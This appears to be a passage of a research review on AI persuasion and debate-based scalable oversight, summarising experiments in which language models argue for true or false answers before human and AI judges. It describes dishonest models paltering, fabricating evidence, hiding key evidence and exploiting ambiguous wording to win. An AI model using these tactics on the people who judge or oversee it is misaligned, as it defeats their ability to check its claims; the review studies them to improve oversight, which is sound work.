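Most experiments on AI persuasion test only one direction, usually the helpful one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a language model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. Belief in the first study initially averaged 55, so people had roughly equal room to move either way.

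| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, neither side has a detectable advantage. The differences between the two directions for Claude, Gemini and Grok were fairly small and did not all point the same way. However, the effects were distributed differently, which the averages don't show. In the first study, arguing against the theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved 7% that far. The false side persuaded many people that the theory might be partly true, while the true side persuaded a smaller number to give it up.

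Participants rated the false side's arguments as slightly stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said those arguments contained more they hadn't heard before. A judge who scores debaters on how good their arguments seem could therefore favour the false side even when both sides shift beliefs equally.

The design limits what the study can show about which falsehoods are easy to defend, because the false claim was nearly always that something hidden was going on. A falsehood of the opposite kind, such as a denial of a real cover-up, might do better or worse. People could be moved further on some topics than on others. The gap between the two directions of persuasion, toward the false claim and toward the true one, was about 39 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and about 18 for the alleged cover-up at Area 51, a US military base. But the gap combines both directions,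 so it does not show on which topics falsehood does best.

#### What the false side needs

When GPT-4o had to be accurate, its arguments for the theories lost about two thirds of their effect, while its arguments against them lost almost none. Part of the drop occurred because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. But even where it did promote the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. Fabricated evidence therefore seems to help the false side.

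A model can persuade people of something false with mostly true statements. In all three GPT-4o studies by Costello and colleagues, most of what the models said in support of conspiracy theories was true, and the most accurate quarter of the conversations in the first two studies still raised belief by about 11 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means choosing true facts and leaving out their context so that they suggest a false conclusion. Kovařík and Carey modelled this situation. The quotation checker that Khan and colleagues gave their judges would catch an invented quotation but not a real one that misleads.

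Unlike the other models in the study, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory that researchers told it to promote, and belief in that theory fell by 14 points. This is good behaviour in a chatbot, but in a debate experiment, a model that won't defend a wrong answer makes the truth look easier to defend than it is.

Persuasiveness also depends on the number of factual claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that limiting how much an AI system could write reduced its persuasiveness to that of expert human persuaders. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for much of the AI's advantage and also predicted which humans were more persuasive. A debater who is free to invent facts can always produce more, so debates without length limits should favor the false side. Word limits reduce that advantage, but they may also leave too little room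 to defend a true answer that depends on many small facts.

Arguing for the true side, by contrast, depends on what evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested whether conversations with a language model could reduce belief in theories about two recent events, the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a conversation about something else, whereas GPT-4o lowered it by 11 to 13 points when participants chose the theories. The studies differ in their participants and comparison groups, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a smaller effect is what one would expect if less evidence is available soon after an event.

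#### Quiz questions with known answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that used quiz questions with right and wrong answers. In the first study, 888 people each answered ten questions with two options. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were arguing for.

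People working alone got 70.2% right. With Claude arguing for the right answer they got 82.4%, and with Claude arguing for the wrong one, 55.1%. Which side did better depends on how one counts:

- In percentage points, falsehood did slightly better, with a loss of 15.1 against a gain of 12.2.
- As a share of the answers that could change, truth did better. It removed about 41% of the errors, while falsehood removed about 22% of the right answers.
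- In odds, they were almost equal. The odds of a right answer were 2.4 to 1 alone, 4.7 to 1 with a truthful Claude and 1.2 to 1 with a deceptive one, so Claude either doubled or halved them.

The results of a second study, which used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, look less favorable to truthful persuasion. By the same calculation, the truthful model multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.7, and the deceptive one divided them by about 2.2. Liu and colleagues warn that a truthful persuader has little room to help when people already know most of the answers. They suggest using questions that people get right about half the time.

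The type of question may also have affected their results. The first study used trivia, questions about illusions, and forecasts. Overall, human persuaders got people to pick the wrong answer in 35.4% of attempts and the right answer in 85.1%. Without the forecasts, the figures are 28.2% and 89.8%. So persuaders must have had more success with wrong answers, and less with right ones, on the forecasts than on the other questions. This fits the research on groups, because nobody can demonstrate the answer to a forecast during a chat, but people may also have known less about those questions to begin with.

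Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for right answers and by 10.3 when arguing for wrong ones. Its heavier use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" statistically explained part of its lead. If a confident tone persuades people, it works for right and wrong answers alike, and it should matter most when the judge has no better evidence.

#### Explanations for false verdicts

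In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them whether each headline was true, with or without an explanation, and they could revise their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. When the AI gave explanations, wrong verdicts changed ratings by 0.40 points more than right ones on true headlines, and by 0.29 points more on false headlines.

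This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the study measured the size of the change in either direction. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. The better people are at judging headlines unaided, the more persuasive deceptive explanations will look on this measure. Costello and colleagues' studies are a fairer test because their participants started near the middle of the scale.

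The study is more useful for comparing one falsehood with another. Without an explanation, calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, while calling a true headline false lowered belief in it by 1.72. Explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72, respectively. If these figures are the full effects, false claims lowered belief in true headlines more than twice as much as they raised belief in false ones. But the regression includes interaction terms. If 1.72 is one of them, the actual fall is 1.72 minus 0.71, or about 1.0, and most of the difference disappears.

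Danry and colleagues also sorted the deceptive explanations by whether their conclusions followed from their premises. Bad logic significantly reduced belief in false headlines (by 0.35 points), making the deception less effective. Belief in true headlines also fell, by 0.31 points, but not significantly. If that fall is real, illogical explanations discredited true headlines slightly better than logical ones. Danry and colleagues concluded that people need a logical case to believe a falsehood but not to doubt a truth. The estimates fit that conclusion, but the one for true headlines is too uncertain to support it strongly.

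There were only 28 headlines, so a few unusual ones could affect any of these comparisons. The earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also included trivia, and one of its examples shows how hard it is to build such a set. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash, even though flight recorders are in fact bright orange.

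### Adding an opponent

In all of these persuasion experiments, people heard only one side before answering. If judges simply added up the effects of both sides, debate with standard GPT-4o wouldn't help on conspiracy theories, because moving a judge 12 points up and 13 points down leaves them about where they started. On a puzzle like the bat and ball, the judge would move towards the truth even without any rebuttal. So on questions like the conspiracy theories, any benefit from debate has to come from the two sides answering each other, which one-sided experiments can't measure.

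Costello and colleagues came closest to measuring it when they corrected the false beliefs they had created. In the first study, after a model argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant in the second study was initially 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, then 99% sure after the first conversation and 10% sure after the correction.

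Correcting a false case can therefore do more than undo its effect. But participants who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12.1 points below their starting point, about twice as far as those who heard the false case and then its correction. Some of the false case's effect may have persisted. The correction also addressed particular false claims rather than the theory as a whole, which could account for some of the difference. In other respects, the experiment favored the truth more than a debate would, because the researchers told participants which side had lied and the false side couldn't reply to the correction.

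People also seem more careful about claims they make under their own name. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues asked participants to draft a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theories reduced the share of participants who would post in support of them by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for them raised it by 8.8 points at most, and even that increase was not statistically significant. A judge who is accountable for a verdict may be more like someone deciding whether to post than someone rating a private belief, but these studies did not ask participants for verdicts.

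Debate also relies on judges turning against a debater they catch in a falsehood. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers did this to some extent. After seeing through one of Claude's false arguments and staying at least 80% confident in the right answer, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no comparable fall for human persuaders. The quiz takers lost some trust in Claude as a source, rather than in a particular answer, which is useful to someone who keeps dealing with the same unreliable adviser. But in a debate between two copies of one model, general distrust of AI arguments would count equally against both, and the judge would still have to work out which copy was lying.

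## Debate and consultancy experiments with assigned answers

Most experiments with assigned answers use reading comprehension, because a story is easy to hide from a judge. The earliest experiments found no benefit from debate.

### Early experiments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three quotations. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers. They saw only the story for some questions, the story and quotations for others, and the story, quotations and arguments for the rest. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. One possible reason is that the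 two writers on a question worked separately, so neither pointed out flaws in the other's argument.

The group then added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and gave the judges five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% of the time with both rounds, not a significant difference. Correct answers seem to have been easier to argue for. The experimenters paid writers a higher bonus for winning with a wrong answer because they thought correct answers were harder to rebut, and they rated the arguments for correct answers higher in quality. But the better arguments did not help the judges, who could read the story and, as Michael and colleagues suggest, may have learned more by skimming it than from the arguments.

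In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran practice debates at OpenAI on short but confusing physics questions. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. Some divided the problem misleadingly, so that each of their claims was true but together they led to the wrong answer.

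Dishonest debaters could also exploit ambiguous words. In a debate about a floating iceberg with a large air bubble inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't cause a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't change. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was challenged, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the trick.

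To fix this, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what was said later, so it cannot choose whichever meaning has become convenient. This seemed to help, and the team next ran into the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Three larger studies

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Nineteen people argued and judged, and in some sessions GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, argued instead. Khan and colleagues used questions from the same dataset and a later model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second copy of it, without access to the story, picked the most persuasive draft. In this second study, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, and language models also judged.

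| Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |

Because the consultants were assigned the wrong answer half the time, GPT-4-Turbo's 54% accuracy as a judge means that it accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 56 points for the human judges who questioned the same model.

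These averages combine sessions with honest and dishonest consultants, but judges' accuracy differed greatly between the two. In the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran with human consultants, the dishonest ones fooled the judge 40% of the time. If the two kinds were equally common, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges wrongly rejected about 12% of the honest ones. The pattern reversed when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges answered correctly in 87% of the sessions where it was dishonest, but in only 74% of those where it was honest.

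| Consultant | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | about 12% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 26% | 1.77 | 0.24 |

Judges were too lenient with people and too strict with GPT-4. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges were sure once they caught it, but when it was honest, they still had doubts even though they hadn't caught it lying. Each rate comes from only about 40 or 50 sessions, so the rates are rough. Still, a judge's false acceptance rate evidently depends heavily on how skilled the liar is.

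Khan and colleagues varied how persuasively models argued by changing the number of drafts. More drafts made consultants more persuasive, especially those assigned wrong answers, and the judge (GPT-4-Turbo) became less accurate. They suggest that earlier training had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, which left more room for improvement for wrong ones. In debates, more drafts gave the side with the right answer a bigger advantage, and the judge became more accurate.

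Judges' confidence was not always a good indicator of these mistakes. In one form of Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges gave about two thirds of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. But in Michael and colleagues' all-human debates, only 88% of the verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right. The second result is discouraging for Bowman's idea that judges should stay undecided in unclear cases.

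Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether the advantage of debate over consultancy extended beyond stories. They used nine tasks, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing and four language models of varying strength judging. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but it did much less well against judges answering without help. When the judge could not see a text, debate usually helped, though less than letting the judge read it. On text-only tasks where the judge could see everything, debate improved the answers of only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5. It worsened the answers of the weakest judge and of the judge that was as strong as the debaters.

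The evidence that debate beats assigned consultancy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that debate helps a weak judge with hard reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that their judges' training included many questions but few debates, and that the judges might do better with some training in judging debates.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind current ones. Newer models are probably better liars than GPT-4 was, so the sessions with skilled human consultants may be the better guide to them. Later studies broadly agree about consultancy but are less uniform about debate:

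- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges of claims about COVID-19 did better with debate than with assigned consultancy.
- In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58% and consultancy did not help, while results for AI judges were mixed.
- Elasky and colleagues found that proposer-critic debate can help weak judges reward stronger models.
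- In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a cooperative protocol beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, and debate worked better with stronger judges.

### Hidden evidence looks like missing evidence

Suppose a judge asks a consultant whether anything in the story contradicts the consultant's answer. An honest consultant says no because nothing does, and a dishonest one also says no because admitting a contradiction would lose the case. The judge cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding contrary evidence or there is none, which Khan and colleagues identify as the reason dishonest consultants are so hard to catch.

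A judge can learn more from the absence of contrary evidence when an opponent is looking for it. Suppose a passage in the text contradicts each wrong answer but no correct one, and an opponent finds and quotes that passage 80% of the time. If the judge starts at 50% confidence in an answer and the opponent quotes no such passage, the judge's confidence should rise to 83%. Now suppose there is no opponent, and the judge's questions get a dishonest consultant to reveal the passage only 30% of the time. If the questions reveal no such passage, the judge's confidence should rise only to 59%.

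Both teams read through the sessions that judges got wrong and labelled the causes, sometimes several for one session. In both studies, by far the most common cause of mistaken consultancies was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of mistaken consultancies to this, and Khan and colleagues attributed 74%. In a further 14% of Khan and colleagues' mistaken consultancies, the judge accepted a wrong answer even though the consultant had offered no plausible evidence, which looks like truth bias.

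A judge who treated every gap as a sign of deceit, like the buyer in the disclosure games described earlier, would reject many correct answers. Sellers in those games can prove what is true of their goods, but an honest consultant would have to show the judge an entire 6,000-word story to prove that no sentence in it contradicts the answer. Judges in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies saw about 6% of the story on average.

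Persistent questioning helps a little. Michael and colleagues describe cases in which a careful judge drew out the right evidence. When Khan and colleagues gave AI judges more rounds with a consultant, the consultants became less persuasive whichever answer they were assigned, and overall accuracy rose. Michael and colleagues expect questioning to work less well when the evidence is spread over more material than a single story, or when the expert is better at hiding it.

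How easily someone can defend a false answer depends partly on the protocol. If a single passage refutes the answer, a consultant can avoid that passage and may do very well. In a debate, the same answer should be among the easiest to defeat, because the opponent only has to quote the passage.

### Advisers who have to lie

In consultancy with assigned answers, the adviser has to defend a false answer half the time. People would not choose an adviser who is wrong that often, so the experiments may make consultancy look worse than it is. This is the objection behind *Open consultancy*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues agree that consultancy with assigned answers is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

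Accuracy with human consultants depends heavily on how many of them are honest. Judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest ones. If nine in ten consultants had been honest, overall accuracy would have been about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate.

Part of debate's lead may also come just from the judge reading a case for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other.

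| Protocol | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate led single consultancy by nine points on both the easy and the hard questions. Showing the judge a second case, for the other answer, accounts for nearly all of that lead on the easy questions and more than half of it on the hard ones. The debaters' replies to each other can explain only the rest.

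Judges were no better at catching wrong answers when the consultant could choose which answer to defend, even though this should remove the problem of forced lying. In the open consultancy runs of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. A judge who is equally convinced by both has a d' of zero. If the consultant is right on 88% of questions, as it was on those with a hidden text, then 88% of the answers such a judge accepts will be right, the same as with no judge. If the judge rejects a tenth of the answers at random, overall accuracy falls to about 80%.

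In open debate, where an opponent argues against the model's preferred answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. This lowered overall accuracy on the tasks with a hidden text, because the model was usually right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also compared the two forms of consultancy on wrong answers alone, and found that judges were less accurate when the consultant had picked the wrong answer than when the experimenter had assigned it. This is probably because a model picks wrong answers on harder questions, where the judge is also more likely to go wrong, while an experimenter assigns them regardless of difficulty. The result is among the most direct evidence in these studies that some false answers are easier to defend than others, although it doesn't separate the appeal of the answer from the difficulty of the question.

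Assigned consultancy can also make the judge look more accurate than it is, because models are poor at lying on command. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and that prompting could not fix this on datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They recommend QuALITY partly because its long stories contain quotations that seem to support either answer.

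The objection is therefore right about overall accuracy, but it is much weaker against the false acceptance rate, which counts only wrong answers. If anything, the rate measured with assigned answers is probably too low, because the model defends the experimenter's false answers weakly, and those answers are easier to catch than the ones a model would choose.

Discussing Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' results, Roger pointed out that an adviser that learns to be as convincing as possible may not do best by arguing for what it believes, and that their experiment did not test this. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) compares the reward an adviser would get for arguing for the true answer with the reward for arguing for the false one, so it does not need to predict which side the adviser would take.

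### Which falsehoods won debates

An opponent can expose hidden evidence, so false answers that win debates must have some other advantage. The most common one was that the honest side argued badly. Among debates that judges got wrong, Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46%, and Khan and colleagues found that it had chosen quotations poorly in 67%. Judges also made avoidable mistakes. In a third of the wrongly judged debates in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning.

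Better debaters and more patient judges should prevent many of these mistakes. We can learn more about the falsehoods themselves from the other labels. The table shows how often each of four kinds of mistake appeared in mistaken debates. Its last column comes from Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, who read 12 mistaken debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Kind of falsehood | Human debaters (24 mistakes) | GPT-4-Turbo debaters (about 57 mistakes) | Gemini 1.5 Pro debaters, TruthfulQA (12 mistakes) |
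|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the judge's intuition | 29% | 5% | – |
| Hard to refute with a quotation | – | 26% | – |
| The correct answer is only implicit | 4% | 14% | – |
| Exploits an ambiguous question | 8% | – | 50% |

A dash means that the researchers reported no such category. The first two totals are estimates from the published percentages and accuracies.

#### Falsehoods that fit intuition

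Both QuALITY studies selected questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story, and paired the correct answer with the wrong option that careful readers considered most tempting. The false answers therefore already appealed to hurried readers, and a more random selection of questions might produce fewer mistakes of this kind.

Judges must usually have formed these mistaken intuitions as they read the arguments, since in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates they started with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer. Skilled human debaters may be better at creating them than GPT-4-Turbo was, which would help explain why the share was 29% in one study and 5% in the other. But different people did the labelling, so the figures may not be comparable.

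#### Falsehoods that are hard to refute with a quotation

One of Parrish and colleagues' questions asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer says much the same but calls the recipients bounty hunters who are hunting the passengers. A writer defended the wrong answer by quoting the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if a passenger arrived damaged, and added that bounty hunters typically make such demands. The best reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can show that. The opposing writer had to find the next best thing, a line in which the ship says its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. (The example shows how such a falsehood works, whether or not it fooled anyone.)

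Debaters can use the quotation tool to prove what a story contains, but not what it leaves out. Similarly, debaters in the early experiment with handwritten digits were allowed to reveal ink but not blank space.

Khan and colleagues also tested debates in which debaters could use only quotations or only their own prose. AI judges were less accurate with prose alone than with both, because the dishonest side could lie more easily, and they were more accurate with quotations alone than with both. Verified quotations therefore favour the truth on average, but they would probably do less to expose a falsehood that no quotation contradicts, while free argument would still help the debater defending it.

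#### Falsehoods whose correction is only implicit

Sometimes the right answer requires a large inference. Another question from the single-turn experiment asks what showed a space pilot's humility. The correct answer is that he did not realise people in a fashionable bar would consider him a celebrity. To argue for it, a writer had to infer humility from his dreams of visiting the place and his surprise when a woman recognised him. Quotations also supported the wrong answer, his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The judge then has to compare two inferences, and the passages may not make it obvious which is correct. A single mistake could be of both this kind and the previous one.

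#### Falsehoods that exploit an ambiguous question

In six of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the question was naturally ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that supported the wrong answer. The dishonest debater did the same in the iceberg debate, except that the ambiguous word was in the argument instead of the question. In Michael and colleagues' study, 8% of the mistaken debates had questions that depended on slight differences in meaning. They labelled another 13% as having a bad question, with a false premise or a plainly wrong official answer.

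Some of these "falsehoods" may not be entirely false. Debaters in that study, who had read the stories, considered about 10% of the official answers arguable, and the researchers estimated that a judge could expect at most about 92.5% accuracy. When a judge prefers a reasonable reading that the question writer did not have in mind, the error may be in the dataset. But people often ask ambiguous questions in actual use, and an AI system that can choose the reading has an advantage.

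#### Falsehoods that survive a correct refutation

On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a failure that the four kinds don't cover. The wrong answers were chains of reasoning with some statements reversed, such as "is not" in place of "is". In 11 of the 12 wrongly judged debates they read, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge failed to act on it, which is the last-step failure described in the theory. The judge in these debates was the strongest of the four models and as capable as the debaters.

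Obfuscated arguments, a danger raised in theoretical work, were not a significant problem for Michael and colleagues, perhaps because debaters could settle disputes by quoting the story. Their judges also usually ruled against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, without being told to. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In 8% of the debates they misjudged, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it.

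### Shares of mistakes are not error rates

Judges got 12% of all debates wrong. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of these mistaken debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. This doesn't show how often judges go wrong on such questions, because that also depends on how common the questions were in the whole set, and nobody labelled the debates that judges got right.

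| Share of all debates with hard-to-quote answers | Error rate on those | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 9% |
| 10% | 31% | 10% |
| 26% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 6% | 18% |

If such questions were rare, judges have a serious weakness on them. If they made up about a quarter of the set, there is no asymmetry. If they made up half, judges did better on them than on the rest. The first two seem more likely, because a missing quotation would plausibly hurt the honest side, but the published tables don't rule out the third.

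The counts are also small. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the 29% represents seven mistakes and the 4% represents one. Khan and colleagues' judges saw each question in about ten debates, so the roughly 15 mistakes that the 26% represents could come from as few as two questions. The people who assigned the labels already knew that the judge had been wrong, which makes it easier to conclude that an answer was hard to demonstrate.

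Khan and colleagues also pooled the verdicts of several human judges on each question, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This result bears more directly on whether the same false answers keep winning. Most mistakes did not recur consistently enough to change the pooled verdict, and those that did amount to one or two of the 47 questions. It is unclear whether pooling corrected for lapses by judges or for weak performances by honest debaters.

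Taking the majority of several verdicts had a different effect when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. It removed about a fifth of the model's mistakes in debates but slightly lowered its accuracy in consultancies. Voting can't fix an error that recurs, so many of the model's mistakes in consultancies were probably systematic. However, all the verdicts came from one model, so they were bound to share some errors.

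The second result is that human judges' accuracy varied much more from question to question in consultancies with wrong answers than in those with right ones. This would be expected if some false answers were easier to defend than others. But each question had only about five consultancies with a wrong answer, and with so few, chance alone would spread an accuracy that averages 60% about twice as widely as one that averages 95%.

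## Experiments that vary the judge's beliefs or the style of argument

Judges in the story experiments rarely had an opinion before the arguments began, because they had never seen the story. On most real questions, people already lean one way, and they may also have a view of how reliable the adviser is. Several newer experiments measure or manipulate those leanings, and one changes the style of an argument without changing the accusation it supports.

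### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and a randomly assigned side in the consultancies. Judges answered before and after three rounds in which they could ask questions.

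Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained seven percentage points from debate. Consultancy seemed to affect them differently, lowering the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9% and raising that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. But the difference between the groups after consultancy was not significant (p = 0.11) in an analysis that accounted for each person judging several claims. The labels also predicted little about individual claims. Before hearing any arguments, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%.

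What the judge initially thought about the particular claim mattered much more. The published accuracies for consultancy can be rearranged to show how often judges ended up agreeing with the consultant:

| Consultant's answer | Judge already agreed | Judge initially disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong | 81% | 51% |

A falsehood that the judge already believed did better than a truth that the judge had rejected. Wrong answers did 30 points better when the judge already agreed with them, and correct answers did 15 points better. The experimenters randomised the consultant's side but not the judge's first answer, so these differences don't isolate the effect of belief. The claims that judges got wrong at first may just have been harder to assess.

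Overall, the false acceptance rate was 63% and the false rejection rate 16%. Rahman and colleagues write that a consultant who disagreed with the judge often met resistance, but less than one might expect. A wrong consultant talked judges out of a correct answer about half the time.

Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers, which mainstream judges did in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Debate was not clearly better at correcting judges who started out wrong. Among judges highly confident in a wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

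### Judges who expect the adviser to be right

A judge may also accept a falsehood because of who offers it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that an AI system was usually right, though not always. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, questioned the system freely, and then revised their probabilities. The researchers had obtained the system's own answers beforehand, and exactly three of the four were right.

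People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by copying the system's answer every time. Talking to the system typically multiplied the odds that they gave its answer by about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong, so they picked up some signs of error but still moved towards its answer in both cases.

People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the system was wrong, so the false acceptance rate was about 63%. The overall accuracy implies a false rejection rate of about 18%. Both rates are nearly the same as in the COVID-19 consultancies, even though the consultant there was wrong twice as often. In 20 of the 72 successes, the system's replies happened to support the right answer this time. In 40 others, people noticed that the system contradicted itself or worked out the answer by combining several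 replies.

Half of the participants first read the system's arguments for both answers. This made them defer to the system less, and they were more accurate when it was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Reading both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and it made the final probabilities less reliable. It seems to make people more sceptical of the system in general, which helps only when the system is wrong.

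Checking facts independently may not be a better remedy. In the main experiment of the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people who researched the system's answers online became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. This happened whether or not the system had given them guidance on how to check its claims. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They suspect that participants succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy helps less as models improve, because there are fewer questions that people can answer correctly and the model can't.

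### Judges who start from a false picture

Carro, Mester and colleagues designed their questions so that about half of the judges would begin with a relevant false belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and planets around other stars. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true general statement and a false one, and pairs of specific statements that fit them. For example, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt it. The false alternative, that the government funded exploratory research and gave up, fits that person's belief better.

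Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, and each person judged only one exchange. In one experiment, the final question covered a different part of the same topic to test whether the correction carried over.

| Format | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
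|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Debate, related final question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% | 12.4% | 20.2% |

Only the gain in the second row was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Debate and consultancy corrected the same share of people, about one in five, but consultancy misled roughly as many as it corrected, while debate misled very few. The same pattern appeared in the COVID-19 study. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly.

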